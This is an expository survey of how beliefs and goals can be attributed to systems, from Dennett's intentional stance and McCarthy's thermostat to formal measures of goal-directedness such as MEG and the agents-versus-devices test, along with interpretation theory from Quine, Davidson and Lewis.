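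McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, proved a more general result that covers beliefs as well as goals. They describe a system only by how its outputs depend on its earlier inputs and outputs. They then posit an environment that the system might "believe" it is in and an event that counts as success. The system is rational relative to that environment if no other system would have a better chance of succeeding at least once. They showed that for every deterministic system, some environment makes its behaviour the only rational one. An environment in which any departure from the system's actual behaviour makes success impossible will always do this.

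No environment makes a partly random system the *only* rational one, since some non-random system would always do at least as well. But a random system can still count as rational under a trivial interpretation. If no action can succeed, for example, a system that acts on coin tosses does as well as any other. McGregor and colleagues see this as a challenge for anyone who hopes to identify agents by their behaviour, because testing whether *some* goal and beliefs would make a system's behaviour rational doesn't exclude any system.

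### McCarthy's thermostat

John McCarthy had defended talk of a thermostat's beliefs long before this, partly, he said, to be provocative. The thermostat in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold, off when it is a degree too hot, and otherwise leaves it alone. McCarthy ascribed to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed to it no beliefs about anything else, including the weather and whether the heat is on.

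He could be this restrained because he had conditions for judging a whole set of ascriptions at once. He wrote B(s, p) for the claim that a machine in state s believes the sentence p, and asked what makes one choice of B better than another. His main conditions were roughly these:

- The beliefs should be as consistent as possible and include some of their own obvious consequences.
- New beliefs should come from observations, messages or earlier beliefs, and the set should not change too quickly.
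- The machine should, on the whole, do what it believes will achieve its goals.
- If it makes assertions, it should believe them, unless we also ascribe a goal that involves lying.
- We should ascribe no more beliefs than we need to account for its behaviour and internal changes.

The last condition rules out ascribing beliefs to the stone on the table. The stone doesn't change or act, so we can account for it without them. McCarthy also preferred ascriptions that fit a whole family of machines, which gives the thermostat's beliefs modest value. One thermostat may contain a metal strip that bends with heat and another a chip, but the same three beliefs describe both.

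He found the vocabulary handy when the upstairs of his house overheated. Either the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. In fact, neither was mistaken. A controller had tried to shut off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck. Talk of beliefs helped sort out the possible faults, and someone could check each one by looking at the equipment. The same vocabulary would also identify the backwards thermostat as a machine that keeps failing to achieve its goal.

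McCarthy admitted that his conditions were vague and that we can understand a thermostat perfectly well without them. He still doubted that two very different ascriptions would often turn out equally good. He compared the task to solving a cryptogram, for which people almost never find two solutions unless the message is very short. A thermostat's behaviour is simple enough to resemble a very short message, and McCarthy offered a rival interpretation of it, in which the thermostat has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. He said it was not clear which interpretation was better.

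### Prediction and compression

Daniel Dennett argued in *True Believers* (1981) that a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour "reliably and voluminously", and that nothing more is required. On his account, we attribute the beliefs the system ought to have, given where it has been and what concerns it, and the desires it ought to have, given its needs. We can make these attributions before the system acts, whereas we can fill in the utility table only afterwards.

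The intentional stance could also fail to predict behaviour. Dennett asked his readers to imagine "astrological systems", whose behaviour we could predict from a date of birth. As far as anyone knows, no such systems exist, so astrology fails as a way of predicting behaviour, whereas the intentional stance works on people nearly all the time. Even in chess, where a good opponent is hard to predict, Dennett thought the stance could usually rule out about nine-tenths of the legal moves.

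Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, examined the view that belief is whatever an ideal interpreter would attribute. The account would be trivial if the interpreter started with a list of the subject's beliefs. Interpreters also have beliefs themselves, so the account takes some facts about belief for granted. That is a serious limit for a philosophical theory of belief, but an engineer can still predict a machine's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it.

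A more practical worry is that the stance applies to too many things. Dennett applied it to clams, to thermostats, and to apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come. He also mentioned an electrician who protected a water pump by reasoning that lightning wants the best way to ground but can be tricked into taking another. If successful prediction is enough for something to have beliefs, it is hard to say why lightning does not have them.

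Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gave a fuller account of what a successful description captures. He printed several frames of 900 dots, each showing five black bars with a different amount of random noise. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a list of exceptions usually takes fewer bits. The list of exceptions grows as the noise increases, until in the worst frame the description saves nothing. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

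Dennett rejected the even shorter method of naming the frames A to F and sending one letter, because a fair system would need a name for every possible frame. There are 2^900 possible frames, so the longest name would take 900 bits. The same argument works against the utility table. A device that reads whole degrees from 0 to 39 and either heats or doesn't could follow any of 2^40 policies. Listing its policy takes 40 bits. A utility function that marks one action for each reading also takes 40 bits, because it is the same list in another notation.

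"It wants the room at 20 degrees" is much shorter than the list, so it does describe a real pattern in the device's behaviour. But "it heats below 20 degrees" is just as short and mentions no desire, so brevity doesn't show that we need beliefs and desires to describe the pattern. To show that, the BDI description would have to do better than the best mechanical one. Researchers have since tried to measure this advantage.

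Dennett compared beliefs with centres of gravity, which are not physical parts of an object but are useful in physics. He also defined "Dennett's lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost, a point that is just as well defined but useless. Attributing a desire to a thermostat is more useful than that, but it does little to simplify our account of what the thermostat does.

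### Predicting mistakes

The intentional stance assumes that its subject is rational, and people often aren't. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich 2011, reprinting a paper from the early 1980s) describes an astronaut who sends his craft into a spin. He may have got the sum wrong by hand because the computer was down, or seen a nearby asteroid but forgotten to allow for its gravity. We give explanations like these all the time, but a perfectly rational agent would believe everything that follows from its beliefs, so it could make neither mistake. Stich concluded that if we replaced our ordinary notion of belief with Dennett's, we could no longer describe our own errors.

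Stich found two answers in Dennett's writings. One was that when a prediction fails, we first suppose that the person lacked some information or wanted something else, and if that keeps failing, we give up the intentional stance and look at how the person works. Stich replied that we do neither with familiar errors. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich the wrong change, he supposes that the boy is not yet very good at sums, not that the boy values quarters at 23 cents or wants to cheat him of two cents.

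Dennett's other answer concedes more. In *True Believers*, he wrote that we start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downwards as the case requires. He accepted elsewhere that we learn a good deal about people's actual failings from experience, but insisted that this knowledge rests on a framework of what it would be rational to think and do. Stich preferred this answer, which was close to his own view, but saw no need for the ideal of perfect rationality. He thought that we compare other people with ourselves, which is why we cope easily with errors we might make and struggle with bizarre ones.

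It is reasonable to lower our estimate of an agent's rationality after a surprise, but if we may do so after every surprise, any action is compatible with any desire and the explanation becomes circular again. The revised estimate therefore has to predict something, whether the agent is a person or a machine. If the boy goes wrong whenever he has to carry a digit, we can say which customers he will short-change next. Stich's own account raises a further problem for AI. He held that we can't comfortably say what a subject believes when its pattern of inference is very different from ours, and some AI systems reason well on hard problems and then make mistakes that no person would make.

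Stich also doubted that successful prediction is enough for belief. Dennett had admitted that we would be shaken to discover that some "people" were puppets that Martians controlled by radio. Since this discovery would not make the puppets any less predictable, Stich argued that our ordinary notion of belief must also concern what goes on inside. A machine that only looked up stored replies would also raise the question of whether successful prediction is enough.

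### Many interpretations of one machine

Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl and Simon McGregor brought the inside of the machine into the formal account in 2021. They used an "interpretation map", which, as *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) explains, takes each internal state of a machine to a set of probabilities about something it can only partly observe. Call the map ψ, and suppose that input s moves the machine from state m to state m′. The interpretation is consistent if, for every such step,

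ψ(m′) = ψ(m) updated on s by Bayes' rule,

where Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise probabilities in the light of evidence. In other words, the machine must change state in the way that a good reasoner with those beliefs would change its mind.

Even a very simple machine can meet this requirement in several ways. Suppose a machine has one memory cell, which stores the last reading of a sensor as 1 or 0. We can say that the sensor detects an open door, and that a machine storing 1 is certain the door was open at the last reading. We can also say that the sensor detects a closed door, and that a machine storing 1 is certain the door was closed. Or we can say that the machine is always 50% confident that a coin in another building landed heads, as we could equally say of a stone. This interpretation meets the requirement because the readings have nothing to do with the coin, so a good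 reasoner's confidence would not change either.

Biehl and Virgo later extended the approach to systems that act to gain reward. The 2025 papers return to behaviour alone, and McGregor and colleagues show that the beliefs we can attribute from behaviour alone depend on the goal. In one of their examples, an agent's first step leads with probability 0.9 to situation X, where it has already succeeded, and otherwise to Y, where it hasn't. The agent can't tell which situation it is in. Action A would bring another success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. If only the first success matters, the agent should always choose B. We can say either that it acts as if it were certain to be in Y or that it thinks X is far more likely but has nothing left to gain there, since both interpretations fit everything it does.

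McGregor and colleagues count this variety as a strength, because Dennett's stance is a choice and can be taken in more than one way. The variety arises because their conditions require only consistency, so an attributed belief need not resemble the agent's real surroundings, and nothing limits what the goal may be. They acknowledge that their framework cannot rank interpretations, and they doubt that the trivial ones would ever help explain a real agent.

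### Which goals count

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett (1993), a philosopher broadly on Dennett's side, proposed a "unity condition" that excludes most of the trivial cases. It lets us explain behaviour by a goal only if the goal unites episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. A sea creature might wave its tentacles and draw them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One kind of stimulus then produces one kind of movement, so saying that the creature wants food adds nothing. Another animal might dig, climb, chase or wait, depending on what it sees and smells. If its movements share only that each would probably get it food in that setting, we need the notion of getting food to describe the pattern. We can also predict that the animal will go after a rabbit without knowing which movements it will make.

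The thermostat and lightning both fail this test. Bennett allowed for mistakes by requiring only that the animal's situation resemble ones in which the movement would bring it food, so an animal that snaps at a piece of bark may still be hunting flies. He also accepted that unity comes in degrees. A heating system that could open a vent, start a pump or call a plumber, depending on why the room was cold, would be a better candidate for wanting the room warm than McCarthy's thermostat is.

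A small calculation shows how much it matters to limit the possible goals and hold one fixed. Suppose an agent can start from any of ten squares in a maze and can move in four directions from each. It then has 4^10, or 1,048,576, possible policies for its first move. If we allow any utility function, every one of them counts as rational. Suppose instead we decide beforehand that the agent knows the maze and that its goal must be to reach one of eight marked squares by the shortest route. If each goal makes exactly one first move best from each start, at most eight policies are rational, so an agent that follows one of them has passed a test that almost all the others would fail.

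The test is uninformative if we may pick a new goal for each starting square, because we can then explain any set of moves as long as some marked square lies in every direction. So the goal has to stay the same from one situation to the next, and "it wanted the key" is a stronger explanation when the key is in a different place each time.

We can also make the test useless by adjusting the beliefs we attribute. If an agent that supposedly wants to reach the north-east square turns south, we could keep attributing that desire by saying the agent believed there was a wall to the north. Dennett held that a false belief needs a special history, such as an illusion or a lie, that starts from things the believer got right. For the maze agent, we would need to find something it had seen, such as a wall that used to be there, before attributing the wrong turn to a mistaken belief.

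## Measuring whether a goal predicts behaviour

Given a list of possible goals, we can calculate how probable each one makes the agent's behaviour, and compare that with how probable the behaviour is under an explanation that mentions no goal. Researchers have built several measures on this idea, which differ mainly in the goal-free explanation they use.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares the hypothesis that a system is a "device", which follows a rule mapping its inputs to its outputs, with the hypothesis that it is an "agent", which chooses the outputs that best achieve some goal. Both descriptions may be true of the same machine. AlphaGo's policy network can play the board game Go well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of weights, so "it wants to win" is far shorter. The mechanical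 description is better for a falling stone, because Newton's laws explain why it follows a parabola and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't.

The test gives each hypothesis a probability of one half at the start. After a sequence of moves, Bayes' rule gives:

P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)]

The halves cancel, so the result depends only on which hypothesis made the moves more probable.

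Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle in a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their device hypothesis covers rules that pick the triangle's next move from its last move and the kind of cell it is facing. Four possible moves and six kinds of cell make 24 combinations, which allow about 280 trillion (4^24) non-random rules. In each combination, every move starts with a probability of 1/4. If the triangle makes the same move each time that combination comes up, that move's probability rises to 2/5, then 1/2, and so on.

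The agent hypothesis covers four goals, one for each balloon, and assumes that the triangle knows the map. It allows for mistakes by treating every error rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely at first. If a goal makes one move best at each step, the probability of that move under the goal starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3 and then 3/4 as the triangle keeps making the best move. A goal can gain an advantage because good moves in one corridor raise the probability of good moves everywhere, whereas under the device hypothesis the probabilities start afresh in each new combination.

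The table gives the results for six paths. Each figure is the negative natural logarithm of the path's probability, so lower is better, and each extra point means the path is about 2.7 times less probable.

| Path | Device | Agent | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turning whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
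| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Towards the magenta balloon, then to the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The triangle's direct walk to the magenta balloon favours the agent hypothesis by nearly a thousand to one. But the triangle had no goals of its own, because the experimenters could make it follow any path. A probability close to 1 for "agent" therefore describes the path and doesn't establish what produced it.

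For the triangle in the second row, the "device" result shows only that a rule predicts the path better than any of the four balloon goals does. The triangle might still be said to want to avoid walls, a goal that was not on the list. The triangle on the random path came out as a probable device (0.92) only because the test included no third explanation. Pure guessing would give a figure of 138.6 (100 × ln 4) for that path, which is better than the figure for either hypothesis.

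For the path that changes direction, Orseau and colleagues let the agent switch goals on the way. Without switching, the agent's figure was 92.1 and the device hypothesis would have been favoured. Each switch lowers the path's probability, by a factor of about 84 at step 20, so switching helps only if the new goal then predicts many moves.

Equal weights are reasonable for four goals. For an unlimited list, Orseau and colleagues propose halving the weight of a goal or rule for every extra bit in its description. This is one possible answer to the triviality argument, because a goal that just lists a system's moves has a very long description and so gets very little weight. McGregor and colleagues, who proved that such a goal exists for every deterministic system, name the agents-and-devices test as one that must answer this argument.

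The weights also cause a problem. A programming language that can express every device can also express a planner, so we can rewrite any agent as a device by adding a fixed number of bits to its description. The agent hypothesis can then never beat the device hypothesis by more than that number of bits, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues also consider penalising programs that take a long time to run. Everything may then look like an agent, because the time spent on the agent's planning isn't penalised. They suggest doubling the penalty on goals to compensate. They present the result as a subjective probability that depends on the observer's assumptions, which include these penalties.

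### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, asked how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). In slightly simplified notation, it is:

MEG(π, U) = max over q of E[ sum over choices of ( ln q(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

- π is the system's policy, and U is the utility function we suspect it of pursuing.
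- d is a choice, s is the information it depends on, and n is the number of options. A random guess gives each option a probability of 1/n.
- q is a predicted policy. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, we take the most random policy that achieves it. ("Entropy" is a measure of randomness.) This covers agents that pursue U with any degree of skill, and assumes as little else about them as possible.
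- The difference between the two logarithms is the prediction's advantage over guessing on one choice. E averages the total over what the system actually does, and "max" selects the q that predicts best.

In their main example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese. It can see which one, and it moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Let U be +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The predicted policies then have the form

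q(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β),

where β measures how strongly utility guides the choice. At β = 0 the predicted mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it goes to the cheese almost every time. The best prediction matches the real mouse's 0.8, which requires β = ln 2. The calculation is then:

| | Expected log probability |
|---|---|
| Predicting from the goal | 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50 |
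| Guessing | ln 0.5 = −0.69 |
| Score (difference) | 0.19 |

If a mouse always goes to the cheese, we can predict its behaviour with certainty, so the expected log probability of that behaviour is 0 and the mouse's score is 0.69.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. If the mouse goes to the cheese in eight trials out of ten, the best goal-based prediction makes those moves about seven times as probable as random guessing does. The figure rises to 1,024 times if the mouse goes there in all ten.

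Doubling every utility does not change the score, because halving β then gives the same predictions. A measure should have this property, since the units of utility are arbitrary, but a simpler measure might not. If we fixed β at 1, doubling the value of the cheese would improve the expected log probability for the perfect mouse from −0.13 to −0.018, even though the mouse's behaviour would not change.

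Scores range from zero, for a system that chooses at random, to a maximum for a system that always takes the uniquely best option. The maximum is the sum of ln n over all the system's choices, where n is the number of options in each choice. It is 0.69 for one choice between two options and 13.9 for ten choices among four options, so scores from tasks of different sizes are hard to compare. A system that cannot affect the utility always scores zero, because all its policies achieve the same utility and the most random of them picks every option with equal probability.

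The score also stays the same if we multiply every utility by −1. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese therefore scores 0.69 for U, the same as the mouse that always gets the cheese, even though it minimises U. MacDermott and colleagues defend this on the ground that consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. They add that one could make the score negative for a system that does worse than chance. Anyone who wants to know whether the mouse wants cheese needs that correction, because without it a mouse that wants to avoid cheese can also get a perfect score.

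### Goals that nobody specified

If we don't know what a system is pursuing, we can search a set of utility functions and take the highest score. We first have to decide which outcomes the utility may depend on. If it may depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, the mouse can effectively only prefer getting it, prefer not getting it or be indifferent. If the utility may depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy can get the highest possible score, so the measure is trivial. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving the actions out. For the same reason, they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would be uninformative.

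That still leaves many outcomes to choose from. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), which argues that a system is an agent only relative to a frame of reference, suggests that we might select frames by their predictive or explanatory power. But we can't simply select the variables with the highest MEG score, because those would always be the system's own actions.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4 × 10 grid in which an agent has to get from one top corner to the other without entering the cliff squares between them. On 30% of moves, wind pushes the agent an extra square towards the cliff. The goal square is worth 10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1.

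"Measuring Goal-Directedness" uses maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) to score how well a utility function predicts a policy's behaviour. One experiment tested policies that usually chose the best move but sometimes moved at random. The actual reward scored 2.4 when the random-move rate was 10%, and 0.2 when it was 50%. A small neural network was also used to search for the utility function that best predicted each policy, and the functions it found scored 26.1 and 2.9. These functions predicted the moves far better than the reward that the policies were mostly maximising. One likely reason is that MEG expects an agent to make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas these policies made both at the same rate. A low score may therefore mean that we have the right goal but the wrong account of the agent's errors.

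In the other experiment, the policies were optimal and the goal grew from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Many policies can achieve an easy goal, so achieving it is weaker evidence that an agent is pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues say this is why the first column of scores falls, although it rises slightly at the end. The second column stays high because the agent always goes to the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts this very well. But all four squares were equally valuable, and the agent chose those ones because they were nearest, so it would be a mistake to treat the best-scoring utility function as the agent's goal.

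The score also covers only the situations a system encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first move may spend their time in different parts of a grid and get very different scores. A high score in the training levels of Keys and Chests, where chests outnumbered keys, would not have shown how the agent would behave once keys were plentiful. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring the score again after changing the environment. They also think researchers who understood a network's inner workings might be able to tell which outcomes it is pursuing.

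### Looking for goal-directedness inside a network

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, trained classifiers to recognise goal-directed policies. They generated policies in three ways:

1. Choose every action at random.
2. Assign random rewards throughout the environment and find a policy that is optimal for them, or nearly so.
3. Do the same, but leave most of the rewards at or near zero, so that the policy has to look further ahead.

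One definition of a policy's goal-directedness is the probability that a more goal-directed method would produce it, divided by the probability that a less goal-directed method would. A classifier trained on equal numbers of policies from each method can estimate this ratio. If it gives a 90% probability that a policy came from the more goal-directed method, the estimated ratio is 0.9 / 0.1, or 9.

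In random environments with ten states and four actions, the best way to tell policies that were optimal for some reward from random ones was to check whether they got stuck repeating a single state. The optimal policies did this less often. In a taxi simulation, a classifier learned to tell policies with sparse rewards from policies with rewards everywhere. But it failed a basic check, because its ratings stayed about the same when Xu and Rivera altered 70 to 80 actions in each of a set of trained policies so that the taxi went round in loops.

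Xu and Rivera examined a network's activations only in their experiments with LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained some copies on every token of a set of maths texts, and others on only one or ten random tokens from each text. They then used a classifier to predict from a copy's activations which training it had received. The classifier was over 70% accurate, and it could still separate the groups when the copies had trained on a different set of maths problems. This is evidence that the training left a trace, but it is hardly evidence that the trace is a goal. All the copies learned to predict tokens, and it isn't clear why learning from fewer of them should make a model more goal-directed. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that they had no independent way to establish which models were goal-directed.

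In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that this approach can work, because different systems may pursue the same goal by quite different internal means. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks. Classifiers given only a network's weights could not identify which task it had learned. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, but the experiment only weakly supports this. A network's weights determine all its answers, so if the two tasks require different answers, the weights must differ in some relevant way, which the classifiers may have missed.

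### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard also criticise behavioural measures, and MEG in particular, using a variant of the mouse example in which the grid contains no cheese. They argue that every strategy is then optimal, so a mouse that wanders at random counts as pursuing cheese, and they call the definition "too permissive". But nothing this mouse does can affect whether it gets cheese, so its MEG score is zero whatever its policy. In a footnote, they accept the zero but reply that all behaviours are then equally goal-directed. The behaviours are equal only because they all score zero, which means that none of them counts as pursuing cheese.

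If anything, MEG is too strict here. A mouse might search the empty grid corner by corner because it expects to find cheese, and we would naturally say that it wants cheese. It still scores zero because the calculation uses the real grid, which has no cheese. We could use the grid the mouse expects instead, but then we would need evidence of what it expects.

Another variation replaces the mouse with a stone, which cannot move, so its best behaviour is the same as random behaviour. A system with one option scores zero, since ln 1 is 0, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the definition may already cover this case, but only if we list the stone's options correctly. If we include "roll left" and "roll right", and treat the stone as always choosing to stay, it gets the highest possible score for the goal of staying where it is. A system may also fail through lack of ability, so *Evaluating the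 Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's performance with what its capabilities would allow.

Rajcic and Søgaard then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. If both directions have the same utility, the MEG score is zero, because the most random policy with that utility is a fair coin toss, which predicts the mouse's direction no better than the random guessing MEG compares it with. This is true however we draw the causal diagram, although Rajcic and Søgaard think the diagram may matter because the mouse does choose a direction. To get a positive score, we would need a utility that differs between the directions, such as one that rewards falling in later, and that would be a different goal.

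They make a stronger point when they ask how finely we should specify a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheddar might want that piece, any cheese, something yellow, or to stop being hungry. If the cheddar is the only yellow thing and the only food in the grid, all these goals score the same. We could add a lemon to tell wanting cheese from wanting something yellow, but there would always be more goals to tell apart.

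A theorem in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* strengthens this objection. If a system's choices are connected to a later outcome only through an earlier one, the system scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later. A mouse that presses a lever to get cheese therefore scores at least as high for pressing the lever as for getting the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues consider this an advantage, because we can find evidence of a long-term goal without looking far ahead. But it also means we cannot use the score to tell whether pressing the lever is a means or an end.

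In the last variation, a second mouse is after the same cheese, and each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. Rajcic and Søgaard object that MEG treats everything except the agent as background, and that working out the best strategies for both mice soon takes too much computation. If the second mouse has a fixed policy, we can count it as part of the environment and calculate the first mouse's score as usual. We still have to include it, because the first mouse's best move may be to step away from the cheese to mislead its rival, and in a model without the rival that step would look like a mistake. If the second mouse is still learning, the first mouse's score may change as its rival's policy changes.

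Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that these measures show how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. The choice of outcomes, options and candidate goals strongly affects the score. But once we have made those choices, the system's behaviour determines the score, so a mouse that moves at random will not score 0.69 for cheese.

### Harder rivals than guessing

MEG scores a goal by how much better it predicts behaviour than random guessing, which is easy to beat. A mouse with a reflex to turn towards the smell of cheese would get the cheese every time and score 0.69, but the reflex would also predict its moves perfectly, without mentioning a goal. MEG doesn't compare these two explanations. We could compare them by blocking the direct path, so that the mouse has to turn away from the smell first to reach the cheese. A mouse acting on the reflex would push against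 the barrier, while one pursuing the cheese would go round it.

The device hypothesis in the agents-and-devices test is harder to beat because it includes many reflexes of this kind. On the roundabout walk to the blue balloon, guessing would have scored 91.5. The agent hypothesis scored 72.0, which is 19.5 points better than guessing but only 11.5 better than the device hypothesis. The second comparison is still uneven, because the device responds to a single cell while the agent has the whole map. Xu and Rivera also consider random policies a very poor baseline for highly coherent ones, and propose a series of intermediate comparisons.

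Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, tested a belief-and-desire predictor against several rivals. Their simulated pedestrians had stable preferences among 24 destinations, and some of them wrongly believed that certain places were closed. Halfway through each walk, the predictors had to name the destination. These are the results for patterns of false belief that were not in the training data:

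| Predictor | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 4% |
| The pedestrian's most frequent destination | 13% |
| Network that sees only the current path | 26% |
| Network that also sees earlier walks | 26% |
| The same, with extra training to estimate beliefs and desires | 28% |
| Network that must predict from its estimates of beliefs and desires, plus the current path | 34% |

The last network is right about eight times as often as guessing, but it beats its closest rival in the table by only six percentage points. The conditions also favoured it, because the simulator generated the walks from beliefs and desires. The experiment therefore shows that assuming this structure can help predict a system that has it, but leaves open whether any system has it without being built that way.

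Doering and colleagues also removed one part of the network at a time. The network did much worse without the desire part. Removing the belief part changed its accuracy by no more than one percentage point, even though the pedestrians' false beliefs affected where they went.

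## Why behaviour alone does not fix beliefs and goals

Most of the measures in the last section take the agent's beliefs as given. The triangle knew the map, and the mouse's score depended on where the cheese really was. If we have to work out an agent's beliefs and its goal at the same time, we can change one and still explain the same behaviour by changing the other. Someone who takes an umbrella may believe it will rain and want to stay dry, or believe it will be sunny and want shade.

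The trade-off also applies to how strong the belief and the desire are. Suppose carrying an umbrella takes 1 unit of effort, and having it in the rain is worth b units of effort to a person. If p is the probability they give to rain, they should take the umbrella whenever p × b is more than 1. The product is 1.6 when p = 0.8 and b = 2, and also when p = 0.2 and b = 8. So if they take the umbrella, we can't tell from that choice whether they think rain is likely, or think it's unlikely but strongly dislike getting wet.

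Watching someone for longer may not help. Suppose they take an umbrella whenever the forecast is for rain and leave it at home whenever the forecast is for sun. Presumably they trust the forecast and want to stay dry, but they might instead believe the opposite of every forecast and want shade. If they bring in their washing when the forecast is for rain, we can keep the odd interpretation by adding that they don't want the washing to dry. Each new observation may require us to add another strange desire, but none refutes the interpretation. In Imperfect Cognitions' *The nature of representation interview* (2015), the philosopher Robbie Williams describes arguments that "wild and crazy" interpretations can make sense of an agent's actions as well as sensible ones do.

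### Quine and Davidson on interpreting a stranger

W. V. O. Quine's best-known argument suggests that asking a system what it believes or wants would not settle the matter, because its answers also need interpreting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes a translator who meets a speaker of a completely unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator guesses that this means "rabbit" and tests the guess by pointing at various animals and seeing whether the speaker agrees. But whenever a rabbit is present, so is an undetached part of a rabbit, so the speaker would agree in the same cases if the word meant "undetached rabbit part".

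The translator could point to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A "yes" favours whole rabbits over rabbit parts only if the phrase the translator uses for "is the same as" doesn't instead mean "is part of the same rabbit as".

Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct. Noam Chomsky objected that evidence never singles out one theory in any science, and nobody infers that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that translation is worse off, because rival translations would remain even after we had settled on a theory of the whole physical world. He assumed that the only physical facts relevant to meaning are facts about observable behaviour. Anyone who thinks that beliefs are inner states can reject that assumption.

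Quine extended the argument to belief, desire and motive. As *The intentionality of observation* explains, if we had a theory of what someone's words meant, we could ask what they believed and wanted, but on Quine's view the evidence does not settle that theory either.

Donald Davidson argued in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that an interpreter must work out a speaker's meanings and some of their beliefs together. Suppose someone calls emeralds "blue". We can say they use "blue" to mean green and have a true belief about emeralds, or that they mean blue and have a false one. Davidson thought either interpretation would work if we applied it consistently. He compared this to the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, which doesn't make temperature any less real.

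Davidson's interpreter has to follow a principle of charity before interpretation can begin, treating the speaker as a largely rational agent whose beliefs and desires resemble our own. The interpreter may attribute a false belief to the speaker if that makes the speaker easier to understand.

### Lewis's constraints

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gave the interpreter much more information. He imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, including those about his internal parts and history, and asked how far these facts settle what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis proposed six constraints on the answer. The two that matter most in the umbrella case concern rationality and charity.

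- Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis suggested making this precise with decision theory, so that Karl's actual behaviour has the highest expected utility among his options.
- Karl should believe and desire what we would in his place. Lewis allowed for differences in evidence and upbringing. Roughly, one method of learning should lead to our beliefs from our evidence and to Karl's beliefs from his, and one set of basic values should do the same for desires.

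The interpretation that a person wants shade and believes the opposite of every forecast passes the rationality test. It fails the charity test because nothing in the person's history would have taught them that forecasts are always wrong.

Lewis also wanted the meanings we assign to Karl's sentences to be reasonably simple and uniform. He later added a preference for natural properties, which group things that are really alike. Suppose "grue" applies to green things until some date and to blue things afterwards. Until that date, a person who means grue by "green" talks just like the rest of us. Lewis would say that they mean green, because green things have more in common than grue things do. We could argue similarly against attributing to an AI a goal such as "collect keys until March and gems after that".

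Lewis accepted that some indeterminacy would remain. A compulsive thief, for example, may have such confused desires that several interpretations fit equally badly. But he refused to believe that two quite different interpretations could both fit perfectly. He wrote that if someone proved they could, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints. He called this a "credo", and it is more an article of faith than an argument, because no example could count against it.

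*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* warns that any behaviour would confirm the two principles if we adjusted them to fit it, so we have to decide what counts as a reasonable belief before we look at the action.

Choosing an interpretation is harder for an AI system than for Karl. In a postscript, *Radical Interpretation PS*, Lewis said that if Karl is human, we should look for the best interpretation of humans in general and apply it to him, even if another would fit him better individually. It isn't obvious which kind a language model belongs to. It learned from human writing but has no human body or childhood, so asking what we would believe in its place gives less guidance.

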